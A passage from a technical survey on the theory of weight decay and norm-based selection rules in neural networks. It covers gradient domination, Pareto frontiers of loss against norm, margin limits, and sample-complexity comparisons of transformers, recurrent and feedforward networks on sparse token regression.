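∇R(w)·(w − w*) = E[(σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x)) σ′(w·x) (w − w*)·x].

Because σ is increasing, the difference of outputs and (w − w*)·x always have the same sign, so the expectation is of a non-negative quantity. Replacing σ′ with c, and |(w − w*)·x| with |σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x)|/C, gives

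R(w) − R(w*) ≤ (C/(2c)) ‖∇R(w)‖·‖w − w*‖.

Such an inequality, a case of gradient domination, rules out bad stationary points of the population risk.

The proof must still bound the norm of a stationary point ŵ of the penalised training loss. The unit is not homogeneous, but bounded outputs and labels limit the gradient, so λ‖ŵ‖ = ‖∇L̂(ŵ)‖ gives ‖ŵ‖ ≤ Cr/λ. This bound is too weak to use directly when λ is small, so the proof considers two cases. If ‖ŵ‖ ≤ ‖w*‖, gradient domination and gradient convergence suffice. If ‖ŵ‖ > ‖w*‖, the penalty's curvature offsets the error from the larger norm. With λ of order 1/√n, up to a very slowly growing factor, every stationary point has excess risk of order 1/√n, regardless of the number of inputs.

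However, the constant depends on 1/c². For a logistic unit whose inputs w·x lie between −B and B, the slope can be as small as about e^(−B), so 1/c² can be about 22,000 when B = 5.

For ReLU units this argument fails even without hidden layers. Foster and colleagues consider the loss [−y(w·x)]₊ with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and ‖x‖ ≤ 1. The gradient on one sample is −yx when the unit is active and zero otherwise, so a tiny change in w can switch it from one to the other. They construct d nearly parallel inputs for which a suitable w can turn the unit on or off for each input independently. Fitting random signs then gives a gradient complexity of order √(d/n), compared with 1/√n for smooth units. For d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the two expressions are about 0.32 and 0.01.

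A bound independent of d holds again if few inputs lie near the boundary where the unit switches on. If the fraction of inputs within a relative margin γ of this boundary is at most √γ, the gradients converge at a rate of n^(−1/12), which is 0.32 even for a million samples. *Learning Rates for Nonconvex Pairwise Learning* (2021) lists a later technique based on the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of the loss.

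### Targets that depend on a few directions

Weight decay can also discard irrelevant input directions. *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues, 2022) studies targets that depend on d standard Gaussian inputs only through q fixed directions u₁, …, u_q, plus noise. The first layer of a two-layer network with m units is trained by SGD with weight decay, using a fresh sample at every step. The output weights are fixed, with size at most 1/m.

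The proof uses Stein's identity, E[h(x)x] = E[∇h(x)], which holds for Gaussian x. The gradient of the population risk with respect to one unit's weights has the form E[h(x)x], where h depends on x only through the products of x with the network's weight vectors and the target directions. Its derivative ∇h is therefore a combination of these vectors. Let W⊥ be the part of the first-layer weights perpendicular to all the target directions. At a stationary point of R plus the penalty, the perpendicular part of the equation is

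(H + λI)W⊥ = 0,

where H is an m × m matrix that depends on the weights. If λ is large enough to make H + λI invertible, W⊥ must be zero, so every unit ignores all directions that do not affect the target.

For a linear network, H is the product aaᵀ of the output weights, which has no negative eigenvalues, so any λ > 0 is enough. For ReLU units and losses with slope at most 1, the theorem requires mλ to be above about 0.97. SGD then reduces ‖W⊥‖_F/√m to order √(d/n) after n samples. In an experiment with 1,000 ReLU units and two inputs, the weight vectors converged to the one relevant direction with weight decay but not without it.

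From this, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues derive a bound of order √(qd/n) on the generalisation gap, which holds for all bounded output weights and does not depend on the width. With d = 1,000, q = 2 and a million samples, this is about 0.045, before constants. The result bounds only the gap, not the population risk. It also adds little to the norm-based theory. If ‖W‖_F stays of order √m, as at the start of training, the sum of |a|‖w‖ over the units is bounded. Gaussian inputs have length about √d, so the width-free complexity bound for two-layer networks then gives a gap of order √(d/n), without the factor √q.

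Their result on the excess risk is more informative. If q = 1 and the target is an increasing or decreasing function of u·x plus noise, they train the first layer as above, redraw the biases at random and train the output weights on the same data. The excess risk is then of order √(d/n) + 1/√m, up to logarithms, so the required sample size grows almost linearly with d even for a monotone polynomial of high degree p. Kernel methods that treat all input directions alike need a sample size that grows as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to p. Weight decay matters because it removes the random initial directions, leaving the output layer with units that all point along u.

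The theorem requires Gaussian inputs, separate training of the two layers and a large λ. A λ that is too large would also remove the useful directions, since zero weights satisfy W⊥ = 0 too. SGD stays close to the gradient of the population risk because it uses a fresh sample at every step, whereas practitioners reuse a fixed training set.

On a fixed set, the stationarity equation has a different consequence. As *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (2025) writes it for a two-layer ReLU network, each unit's weight vector is

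w = (a/(λn)) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) 1[w·xᵢ > 0] xᵢ,

a combination of the training inputs. With fewer samples than input dimensions, these inputs need not span the target directions, and the lower bound for feedforward networks in the 2025 comparison with transformers relies on this limitation.

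## When the three rules select the same network

For the network f(x) = a·w·x with one training sample, the two ERM rules and the non-zero stationary points give the same weights when B, ε and λ match. A global minimiser of the penalised loss always solves both ERM problems for matching B and ε, but those problems can also have solutions that do not minimise the penalised loss for any λ.

### From the penalty to the constraints

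Let θ̂ be a global minimiser of L̂(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² for some λ > 0. Then, for every θ,

L̂(θ) − L̂(θ̂) ≥ (λ/2)(‖θ̂‖² − ‖θ‖²).

If ‖θ‖ ≤ ‖θ̂‖, the right side is at least zero, so L̂(θ) ≥ L̂(θ̂). Therefore θ̂ solves norm-constrained ERM with B = ‖θ̂‖. If L̂(θ) ≤ L̂(θ̂), the left side is at most zero, so ‖θ‖ ≥ ‖θ̂‖. Therefore θ̂ also solves min-norm ε-ERM with ε = L̂(θ̂) − min L̂.

The proof works for any architecture and any loss, but the matching B and ε depend on the sample.

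Any non-zero output θ̂ of min-norm ε-ERM also solves norm-constrained ERM with norm bound ‖θ̂‖. If some network of norm at most ‖θ̂‖ had a lower training loss, shrinking its weights slightly would keep its loss below that of θ̂, because L̂ is continuous. The shrunken network would then meet the tolerance with a smaller norm than θ̂, which is impossible because θ̂ has the smallest norm within the tolerance. So θ̂ lies on the Pareto frontier. Conversely, every network on the frontier has the smallest norm at its own training loss, so min-norm ε-ERM returns it for a suitable ε.

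### Frontier points that no penalty selects

Suppose there are only three networks, with (training loss, squared norm) equal to (1, 0), (0.6, 0.5) and (0, 1). All three are on the Pareto frontier. Norm-constrained ERM with B² = 0.5 returns the middle network, and so does min-norm ε-ERM with ε = 0.6. The penalised losses are 1, 0.6 + λ/4 and λ/2. The middle network has a lower penalised loss than (1, 0) only if λ < 1.6, and a lower one than (0, 1) only if λ > 2.4, so no λ selects it.

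In a plot of loss against squared norm, networks with the same penalised loss lie on a straight line of slope −λ/2. The line through the two outer networks passes through (0.5, 0.5), below the middle network, so for every λ one of the outer networks has a lower penalised loss than the middle one.

A real network can behave in the same way. Take f(x) = w₁w₂w₃x with the single sample x = y = 1, and let p be the product of the weights. The smallest squared norm for a given p > 0 is 3p^(2/3), with all three weights equal in size. The frontier therefore consists of the points with loss ½(1 − p)² and squared norm 3p^(2/3), for p between 0 and 1. Setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero gives λ = (1 − p)p^(1/3). At this λ the penalised loss is

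½ + ½p(1 − 2p),

which is below the origin's value of ½ only if p > ½. No penalty strength selects the frontier points with predictions between 0 and ½.

| λ | Predictions at all stationary points | Prediction of the global minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0, 0.15, 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0, 0.03, 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.001, 0.90 | 0.90 |

When λ falls below about 0.397, the global minimiser's prediction jumps from 0 to ½. Under norm-constrained ERM, the prediction is (B²/3)^(3/2), which rises smoothly with B and equals 0.125 at B² = 0.75.

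The frontier points that the penalty skips are still stationary points of the penalised loss. If a network θ on the boundary of the ball has the lowest training loss in the ball, and L̂ is differentiable at θ, then −∇L̂(θ) must be zero or point straight outwards, because otherwise a small move within the ball would lower the loss. So ∇L̂(θ) + λθ = 0 for some λ ≥ 0. In the example, the frontier point at B² = 0.75 corresponds to λ = 0.4375. At that λ, the point is a saddle of the penalised loss, and its penalised loss is higher than the origin's.

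### Why two layers of unlimited width leave no gaps

The converse holds for two-layer networks because their representation cost C₂ is a convex function of f. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, prove two properties of the cost at every depth L when biases carry no penalty. Placing two networks side by side and adding their outputs shows that

C_L(f + g) ≤ C_L(f) + C_L(g).

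Multiplying every weight by t^(1/L), and adjusting the biases to match, multiplies the function by t and the cost by t^(2/L), so

C_L(tf) = t^(2/L) C_L(f).

For L = 2 the exponent is 1, and together the two properties give C₂(½f + ½g) ≤ ½C₂(f) + ½C₂(g).

The squared loss is also convex in the predictions. Averaging the predictions of two frontier networks therefore gives a function whose loss and cost are both at most the averages of theirs. The frontier of loss against norm is then a convex curve, so at every point some straight line touches it from below, and the slope of that line determines λ. This may not give a positive λ at the end of the frontier where the training loss reaches its minimum, because the line there can be flat, which corresponds to λ = 0. In the example a·w·x, λ = 1 − p selects each prediction p below 1, but no positive λ selects p = 1.

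With the squared loss, mixing two networks that make different predictions on the sample gives a loss strictly below the corresponding average of their losses. The frontier then has no straight stretches, and each λ > 0 selects a single pair of loss and norm, though several functions can share that pair.

Mixing two networks with m units each can take 2m units, so the argument assumes that width is not a constraint. But only the n predictions on the training set affect the loss, and by Carathéodory's theorem on convex combinations, at most n + 1 units can reproduce them with the same norm. A width of n + 1 is therefore enough for the equivalence. *Benignity of loss landscape with weight decay* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses a result that some global minimiser of the penalised loss has only n + 1 non-zero units.

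### What changes with three or more layers

At depth three, halving a function lowers its cost only to about 63% (2^(−2/3)) of its previous value. The cost is therefore not convex, and minimisers of the penalised loss can miss parts of the frontier.

In the three-weight example, a penalty on ‖θ‖³, unlike ordinary weight decay, selects every frontier point short of p = 1. This is because the product p is proportional to ‖θ‖³ when the weights are equal in size, which makes the loss a convex function of ‖θ‖³. *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks* (2022) describes a similar case in networks with one ReLU layer and L − 2 additional linear layers. If the function has a single input variable, its representation cost is the two-layer cost raised to the power 2/L. Both ERM rules then select the same functions as with two layers once the radius is rescaled, but ordinary weight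 decay may not.

Changing the power of the norm does not always restore convexity. For L > 2 and at least two inputs and two outputs, Ongie and Parhi prove that the functions of cost at most 1 do not form a convex set. They take two functions that each use one ReLU unit per hidden layer. The functions respond to perpendicular input directions and write to different outputs, and each has cost 1. In a region where both are active, their average has a derivative matrix with two singular values of ½. Ongie and Parhi show that the product of the two largest singular values of this matrix is at most (C_L/2)^L, so

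C_L ≥ 2^(1−2/L),

and the first property above gives the same value as an upper bound. The average therefore costs about 1.26 at depth three and 1.41 at depth four. Their proof needs two outputs, so it does not cover the single-output networks in the other examples.

In 2024 Parkinson and colleagues left open whether a minimum-norm network exists when L > 2. Ongie and Parhi have since proved that a minimiser exists at every depth and that hidden layers of at most n² units are enough. Their theorem allows the loss term to be infinite, so it covers min-norm ε-ERM if that term is set to zero when the training loss is within the tolerance and to infinity otherwise. Their objective does not penalise biases, whereas Parkinson and colleagues penalise them.

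No explicit formula for C_L is known for L > 2, so one cannot say in general which frontier points weight decay does not select. Ongie and Parhi also leave open whether the L/2-th power of the cost is equivalent to a true norm, up to constant factors. Such a norm would give a convex penalty that approximates the cost of a deep network.

### The limit of a vanishing penalty

Suppose that the network can interpolate the sample, and let θ₀ be an interpolating network of smallest norm. For the squared loss, comparing the minimiser θ_λ of the penalised loss with θ₀ gives

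L̂(θ_λ) + (λ/2)‖θ_λ‖² ≤ (λ/2)‖θ₀‖².

For every λ, ‖θ_λ‖ ≤ ‖θ₀‖ and the training loss is at most (λ/2)‖θ₀‖², which goes to zero with λ. At a fixed width, any limit of θ_λ as λ → 0 fits every label with norm at most ‖θ₀‖ and is therefore a minimum-norm interpolant.

The limit need not be unique, because minimum-norm interpolants can differ away from the data. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) cites a result by Boursier and Flammarion that gives uniqueness for functions of one variable. They add a linear term to a two-layer network and include the biases in the norm, which changes the penalty on f to ∫√(1 + x²)|f″(x)| dx. Because √(1 + x²) is strictly convex, a single kink now has a smaller penalty than a gradual bend. The minimum-norm interpolant is then unique and has finitely many units.

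For classification with labels ±1, the usual loss is the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). It is never zero, so if a homogeneous network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss. The norm of the penalised minimiser therefore grows without limit as λ → 0, and only its direction can converge. For a network with homogeneity degree k, the normalised margin is

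γ(θ) = minᵢ yᵢ f(θ/‖θ‖; xᵢ),

the smallest correct output on the sample after one rescales the weights to norm 1. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, prove that γ(θ_λ) converges to the largest possible normalised margin γ* as λ → 0, provided γ* > 0. The theorem covers ReLU networks without biases at any depth and width.

One can prove this from the result that θ_λ has the lowest training loss in its own ball. Let s = ‖θ_λ‖, and let θ* have norm 1 and margin γ*. The training loss of θ_λ is at least 1/n times the loss on its worst example, and the loss of sθ* is at most exp(−sᵏγ*). For small enough λ the margin of θ_λ is positive, and then

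exp(−sᵏγ(θ_λ))/(2n) ≤ L̂(θ_λ) ≤ L̂(sθ*) ≤ exp(−sᵏγ*).

Taking logarithms gives γ(θ_λ) ≥ γ* − log(2n)/sᵏ, and s grows without limit.

The margin may converge slowly to γ*. For 1,000 samples, this bound guarantees a margin of at least half of γ* once sᵏγ* reaches 15.2, when the training loss is below 3 × 10⁻⁷. For 90% of γ*, sᵏγ* must reach 76, when the training loss is below 10⁻³³. Since sᵏ grows only like log(1/λ), reaching a constant fraction of γ* takes a λ that is a power of 1/n, but getting much closer requires a far smaller λ.

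A large margin also limits the test error. After one rescales the weights to norm 1, the product of the layer norms is at most L^(−L/2). The complexity bound of Golowich and colleagues then gives an error rate of order

r/(γ* L^((L−1)/2) √n)

for inputs of length at most r, plus small confidence terms. Wei and colleagues point out that γ* cannot fall when a network gets wider, because a wider network can copy a narrower one and set the remaining weights to zero. The guarantee therefore never gets worse with width.

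### A regularised network against its kernel

Wei and colleagues use this result to show that a penalty can reduce sample complexity. They compare a two-layer ReLU network with its neural tangent kernel K, which describes a very wide network whose weights start large and random and barely change during training. Such a network behaves like a linear model on fixed random features, with predictions of the form Σᵢ βᵢK(xᵢ, x). Weight decay breaks this correspondence because it eventually moves the weights far from their initial values.

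In their construction, only the first two of d input coordinates carry information about the label. The pair (x₁, x₂) takes the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) with equal probability. The label is +1 for the first two values and −1 for the others. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are independent random signs. Four ReLU units compute the label exactly:

y = [x₁]₊ + [−x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊ − [−x₂]₊.

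This network has squared norm 8, so γ* is at least 1/8 for any d. The inputs have length √(d − 1), so the margin bound gives an error rate of order √(d/n). The theorem applies to the global minimiser of the penalised logistic loss for any width of at least four, if λ is below some inverse power of n.

For the kernel, they prove that with probability at least 1 − d⁻⁵, no choice of the coefficients βᵢ gets the error rate below a fixed constant when n ≤ d². The label equals x₁² − x₂², and the kernel treats all input directions alike, so it does not favour this function over other quadratics built from the roughly d²/2 products of two coordinates. The network can align its units with x₁ and x₂. The number of samples needed for a small error therefore grows like d for the regularised network and at least like d² for its kernel. They prove the same gap for the squared loss capped at 1.

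The theorem proves a difference in growth rates, which need not appear at moderate d. With γ* = 1/8, the formula r/(γ*√(2n)) is about 5.7√(d/n), so an error rate of 10% requires about 3,200d samples, before accounting for the theorem's unspecified constant. This is fewer than d² only when d is above 3,200.

They also trained two-layer networks on 200 samples with 20 inputs each, labelled by a network with ten hidden units, and averaged the results over 20 trials. A penalty with λ = 0.001 gave a larger margin and higher test accuracy than no penalty. Without the penalty, few units changed which inputs activated them, as the kernel description predicts.

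The generalisation theorem assumes a global minimiser, so Wei and colleagues also study how to find one. For two-layer networks of infinite width with smooth activations, they prove that a modified gradient flow reaches a penalised loss within ε of the minimum in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. The modified flow in effect replaces a tiny fraction of the units with random ones at every step. The proof uses the convexity of the penalised loss in the distribution of units, which is a form of the convexity that makes the frontier convex at depth two.

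### Which theorems carry over from one rule to another

A lower bound for min-norm ε-ERM need not apply to norm-constrained ERM. The small-norm interpolant argument of Parkinson and colleagues covers only rules that return a point on the Pareto frontier, and norm-constrained ERM with a large radius need not do so. If the ball contains both the small-norm interpolant and a larger-norm network that fits all the labels and predicts well, norm-constrained ERM can return either. The lower bound then shows only that some outputs of the rule predict poorly.

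Requiring norm-constrained ERM to return the smallest-norm network among those with the lowest loss closes this gap, because its output then lies on the Pareto frontier. The gap does not arise if the loss is logistic and the returned network classifies every training example correctly. That network must have norm exactly B, since if its norm were smaller, scaling it up would lower the loss further.

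An upper bound for global minimisers of the penalised loss also need not hold at its other stationary points. In the three-weight example with λ = 0.3, suppose the true function is y = x and E[x²] = 1. The population risk is then ½(1 − p)². The global minimiser has p ≈ 0.65 and a risk of about 0.06, but the stationary points with p ≈ 0.03 and p = 0 have risks of about 0.47 and 0.5. A theorem that bounds the minimiser's risk by 0.1 would be false at those two points. The point with p ≈ 0.03 is a saddle, but the origin is a local minimum, as in every linear network with two or more hidden layers.

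Local minima of this kind can also occur in very wide networks. Boursier and colleagues construct data for which gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network, with small initial weights and a small λ, converges to a stationary point that fits the data but is not a global minimiser, however wide the network is.

A bound that holds for every stationary point at every λ > 0 covers the frontier points where ∇L̂ is not zero, since each is stationary for some λ. A bound for one fixed λ does not cover them all. In the three-weight example, norm-constrained ERM with B² = 0.75 returns a network that is stationary only at λ = 0.4375. Even the broader bound does not cover non-zero minimum-norm interpolants, because ∇L̂ = 0 there and so ∇L̂(θ) + λθ is non-zero for every λ > 0.

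## One learning problem analysed with all three rules

When architectures are analysed with different selection rules, a difference between their bounds might come from the rules rather than the architectures. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues use norm-constrained ERM for their upper bounds, and min-norm ε-ERM and regularised stationary points for their lower bounds. All the theorems concern one family of problems, so we can check whether the ranking of the architectures stays the same when the same rule is used for all of them.

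### Sparse token regression

An input is a sequence of N tokens. Token i consists of a vector xᵢ of d numbers and a list tᵢ of q positions between 1 and N. The correct output at position i is

yᵢ = g(x at the q positions listed in tᵢ),

where g is the same function at every position. With q = 2 and t₃ = (1, 5), for example, the third output is g(x₁, x₅). Each output depends on only qd of the Nd numbers in the sequence, but which ones changes with the position and the sequence. In the simple version of the problem, all positions in a sequence have the same list, so all N outputs are equal.

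The risk averages ½(f − y)² over the N positions. Each training sample is labelled either at all positions or at one random position. The upper bounds hold for any g that a two-layer ReLU network with bounded weights can approximate. The lower bounds for feedforward and recurrent networks use q = 1, standard normal tokens and labels yᵢ = u·x, where x is the token that tᵢ indexes and u is an unknown unit vector. These labels have variance 1, so a network that always outputs zero has population risk ½.

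### What a transformer needs

The transformer in this analysis has one attention layer with H heads, followed by a two-layer ReLU network. At each position, a head outputs a weighted average of all the tokens. The weight on token j at position i is proportional to exp(zᵢᵀWzⱼ), where W is the head's trainable matrix. The vector zᵢ contains xᵢ, a code for the position i and codes for the positions in tᵢ. The codes are unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most ½. Random sign vectors with order log N coordinates have this property.

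The proof constructs a network with q heads, one for each entry of the list. Head h compares the code of the h-th listed position with the code of every token. Its matrix is α times the identity on the block that makes this comparison and zero elsewhere. With the paper's scaling of the codes, the listed token has a score of αd/q and every other token at most αd/(2q). All the other tokens together therefore receive at most a share N·exp(−αd/(2q)) of the weight, and

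α = (2q/d) log(N/δ)

reduces this share to δ. For N = 1,000, d = 10, q = 1 and δ = 0.01, α is about 2.3. At a million tokens it is about 3.7, so the weights grow very slowly with the length of the sequence. The ReLU network then receives the q relevant tokens and computes g.

Suppose that m ReLU units approximate g with a squared error of at most e. For norm-constrained ERM over such transformers with clipped outputs, the population risk is, with high probability, at most of order

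e + √((mq(d + q) + q³ + qd²)/n),

up to logarithms, which contain the only dependence on N. For a linear g, m = 2 is enough and e can be as small as we like. With d = 10 and q = 1 the formula then gives 0.1 at about 12,300 samples.

But the logarithms can be large. In the paper's experiments, a code has about 5 log N coordinates, which is 34 for N = 1,000. The vector zᵢ then has 78 coordinates and W has 6,084 entries, while the formula counts only d² = 100. Counting them all raises the number of samples from 12,300 to about 620,000, before constants. The proof relies mainly on the number of weights, and the norm limit enters mostly through logarithms. The bound is therefore weaker for wider networks, unlike the norm-based bounds for two-layer networks of any width.

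At least about q heads are necessary. Let g be the sum of the squared lengths of the q listed tokens, minus its mean and divided by √(qd). Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues construct a distribution of sequences for which every transformer with H heads satisfies

2R(θ) ≥ 1 − H(q + d)/(qd),

however large its weights and however many samples it has. For q = 10 and d = 1,000, the right side is about 0.5 with five heads. H heads retrieve only H averages of tokens, and the squared lengths depend on all qd coordinates. For the mean of the listed tokens, by contrast, a single head is enough.

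### Recurrent networks on the simple version

A bidirectional recurrent network reads the sequence once from each end and updates an internal state at every token. Its output at position i depends on token i and the two states at that position. In the simple version, every token contains the shared list, so the network can test each token for relevance as it reads.

In the proof, the state has q slots of d numbers each. At step i the network adds xᵢ to slot l if i is the l-th listed position, and adds zero otherwise. The added vector equals 2xᵢ[c − ½]₊, where c is the inner product of the two position codes, because c is 1 for a match and at most ½ otherwise. A ReLU network only approximates this product, and an error of size s at each step could add up to Ns over the sequence. An extra ReLU layer therefore sets small values to exactly zero, so errors arise only at the q relevant steps and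 total at most √q·s.

The resulting bound for norm-constrained ERM is of order

e + √(poly(d, q, m, 1/e, log(nN))/n),

with an unspecified polynomial that also depends on the weights of the network approximating g. In this theorem, the extra limit on how strongly each state can affect the next means that a change in the state may alter the update by at most a factor α_N ≤ 1/N. Without such a limit, a small change in the weights can grow by a factor (1 + α_N)ᴺ over the sequence. The complexity bound contains the logarithm of this factor, N log(1 + α_N), which grows in proportion to N for a fixed α_N but is at most 1 for α_N ≤ 1/N. The constructed network satisfies the constraint with α_N = 0, because what it adds to the state does not depend on the state.

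### Why feedforward networks need Nd samples

The feedforward network in the comparison joins the N token vectors into one vector x with Nd coordinates and multiplies it by a matrix W. The later layers can be of any kind and width, including attention layers, and can process the lists in any way. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that the network still needs order Nd samples on the simple version.

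Let w be a row of W. The training loss depends on w only through the n numbers w·x⁽¹⁾, …, w·x⁽ⁿ⁾, where x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th training input. As in a two-layer ReLU network, its gradient with respect to w is therefore a combination of these inputs, (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢx⁽ⁱ⁾, and at a regularised stationary point

w = −(1/(λn)) Σᵢ cᵢx⁽ⁱ⁾.

Every row therefore lies in the span S of the training inputs, for every λ > 0 and every differentiable loss.

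Min-norm ε-ERM leads to the same restriction. Projecting each row of W onto S changes none of the numbers w·x⁽ⁱ⁾, so the training loss stays the same. The norm of W falls unless every row was already in S, so the smallest-norm network has all its rows in S. The paper's definition counts only the norm of W, not the later layers. One could then keep shrinking W and enlarging the next layer to compensate, so a minimum need not exist. Including all the weights in the norm removes this problem, and the projection argument still works because projection leaves the later layers unchanged.

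The prediction on a new input x now depends only on the lists and on the projection of x onto S. Let v_t be the vector with Nd coordinates that contains u in the block of token t and zeros elsewhere, so that the label is v_t·x. For standard normal inputs, the part of x perpendicular to S is independent of the projection. No function of the projection can predict its contribution to the label, so the mean squared error is at least 1 − ‖P_S v_t‖², where P_S is the projection onto S. S has n of the Nd dimensions, so ‖P_S v_t‖² is n/(Nd) on average over t and u. For some u, therefore,

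2R(θ̂) ≥ 1 − n/(Nd).

With N = 1,000, d = 10 and n = 5,000, the mean squared error is at least 0.5 and the population risk is at least 0.25, which is half the risk of always predicting zero. A population risk of 0.1 requires at least 8,000 samples. The same bound holds for each fixed u on average over the training inputs, because the span of Gaussian inputs is equally likely to have any orientation. Earlier comparisons with transformers showed only that a feedforward network needs a large width.

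The argument depends on convergence because, under plain gradient descent with weight decay, the part of W perpendicular to S shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ) at every step and reaches zero only in the limit. Before then, if W is wide enough, what remains of the random initial weights can preserve all of x, and suitable later layers could compute the target.

### Shared weights and rotated inputs

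Transformers and recurrent networks apply the same matrices to every token, so the span argument limits them much less. In the transformer with q = 1, each token has 78 coordinates and each sequence has one labelled position. At a stationary point, the first-layer rows of its ReLU network lie in the span of the n attention outputs at the labelled positions. Each output has 78 coordinates, so this restriction generally disappears once n reaches 78. The attention matrix lies in the span of n matrices with 6,084 entries each. The dimensions 78 and 6,084 grow with N only through the length of the codes, whereas a feedforward network has to cover Nd = 10,000 dimensions when N = 1,000.

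*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) gives a related argument that does not require convergence. It considers networks whose first layer is fully connected and starts with independent Gaussian weights. If we apply the same rotation to all training and test inputs, the initial weights have the same distribution in the rotated coordinates, and each SGD update to the first-layer weights rotates with the inputs. The distribution of the predictions therefore does not change, with or without momentum and weight decay.

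In the simplest example, the inputs are coordinate vectors eᵢ or −eᵢ in d dimensions, and the label is the sign. After d/2 samples, at least half of the coordinates have not appeared. A new input along one of these is perpendicular to every training input. The predictions of a rotation-invariant algorithm depend only on the inner products with the training inputs, so it cannot distinguish eᵢ from −eᵢ and is wrong on half of such inputs. Its overall error rate is therefore at least 25%, although a learner that treats all coordinates alike needs only to use the sign of the non-zero entry.

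Li and colleagues trace the idea to a 2004 paper by Ng on logistic regression. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) notes that the sample complexity grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs under a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, but at least linearly in the worst case for rotation-invariant algorithms. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) describes the general method, which is to average over all rotated versions of a problem. A rotation-invariant algorithm has the same loss on each version, so its loss is at least that of the best predictor for a randomly rotated problem.

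For the simple version of token regression, this method gives a much stronger bound than the span argument. A rotation turns v₁, …, v_N into N arbitrary perpendicular unit vectors, and a rotation-invariant algorithm has to do equally well on all such sets. On average, only n/N training samples have a list that names token t, and each gives one linear measurement of v_t. Even a learner that already has the other N − 1 vectors must still find v_t in a space of Nd − N + 1 dimensions. On average over training sets, therefore,

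2R(θ̂) ≥ 1 − n/(N(Nd − N + 1)).

For N = 1,000 and d = 10, the denominator is about 9 million, so a risk of 0.1 requires about 7.2 million samples, compared with 8,000 from the span argument. The span bound is lower because it allows the later layers to depend on u, as if the network had already learned that all tokens share the same direction. A rotation-invariant algorithm cannot exploit this shared structure, because rotating the whole input destroys it.

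The rotation bound does not apply to the Adam optimiser, to penalties on absolute weights, or to layers that apply one matrix to each token separately. For Adam, Li and colleagues use the weaker fact that reordering the input coordinates does not affect training. This still shows that, on a task resembling texture classification, training with Adam needs a number of samples at least proportional to the number of input coordinates, whereas ERM over convolutional networks needs only a constant number.

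### Why recurrent networks fail on the general version

When each position has its own list, the recurrent network receives tⱼ only at position j. To answer every possible request, the two states there must already contain the N − 1 numbers u·x_k for all the other tokens k. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues derive a lower bound on weight norms from this requirement.

Take e^(cN) random sequences that agree in token j, for a small constant c. With positive probability, their lists of N − 1 numbers all differ from one another by a distance of order √N. If the network's risk is below a certain constant, its answers are accurate for at least half of the sequences, so their states must be far apart too. Let U be the matrix that the output network applies to the states, which have bounded length, and let ℓ limit how strongly the rest of the output network can react to a change in its input. A ball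 of radius proportional to ‖U‖ must then contain about e^(cN) points separated by a distance of order 1/ℓ. Bounds on such packings imply, for states with d_h coordinates, that

d_h ≥ C·N/log(1 + ℓ²‖U‖²) and ℓ²‖U‖² ≥ C·N/log(1 + d_h),

where C is a positive constant and ‖U‖ is the spectral norm. For a fixed ℓ, the norm of U must therefore be of order √N, up to logarithms.

A network can overfit with much smaller weights when each training sequence has a label at only one position. It can compute the label from the token at that position without using its states, even though the token and label are usually unrelated. The proof projects the n labelled tokens onto a random direction. With constant probability, neighbouring projections are at least of order 1/n² apart, so a piecewise linear function can fit all n labels. After rescaling, the network that computes this function has squared norm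 of order n³. For small n, the small-norm interpolant argument that Parkinson and colleagues used for depth then shows that min-norm ε-ERM returns a network whose norm is too small for it to generalise.

The theorem assumes that the state's width and the weight norm are at most exponential in a small power of N. Then, for any ε ≥ 0 and n up to order N^c₁, the mean squared error exceeds a constant with at least constant probability.

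The exponent c₁ is small because the network can spread the required factor of √N over all L layers of its output network. The total squared norm then needs to be only of order N^(1/L), up to logarithms, and setting this equal to n³ gives n of order N^(1/(3L)). For L = 2 and a million tokens, that is about ten samples, ignoring constants. The feedforward bound at the same length, with d = 10, is of order ten million. The recurrent theorem thus shows that the sample complexity must grow with N, but it does not rule out a small sample complexity at practical lengths.

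The proof also does not cover training with labels at all N positions. The interpolant would then have to fit nN labels, and the same construction gives it a squared norm of order (nN)³, which is more than good prediction requires. The transformer's upper bound covers both kinds of labels.

### The experiments

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues trained all three architectures with AdamW (Adam with decoupled weight decay) on tasks with q = 1, d = 10, standard normal tokens and a linear g. They counted the samples needed to reach a given test mean squared error, averaged over five runs. On the general task, where the threshold was 0.7, both feedforward and recurrent networks needed many more samples as N grew. On the simple task, where it was 0.02, the recurrent networks' sample count was closer to that of the transformers and grew much more slowly with N than that of the feedforward networks.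 With 100 tokens, the transformer's trained attention matrix had the pattern from the proof, although training used the product of two separate matrices in place of W.

This ordering agrees with the theorems, but the experiments test them only indirectly. Training was online, with fresh samples instead of a fixed training set, so the counts depend on the speed of optimisation as well as the statistical limit. Neither online training nor AdamW implements any of the three rules. The threshold of 0.7 on the general task is also lenient, since always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

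### Whether the comparison is fair

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues discuss fairness mainly with respect to inputs. The transformer receives the lists in a convenient code, so the lower bounds allow the other architectures to process the lists arbitrarily. They remark that one can relate norm-constrained ERM to min-norm ε-ERM through the increase in training loss that the constraint causes. They also note that their class of feedforward algorithms is broader than constrained ERM, because it includes the ideal output of gradient methods with weight decay. They do not work out each architecture under each rule, but most cases follow from the arguments already given.

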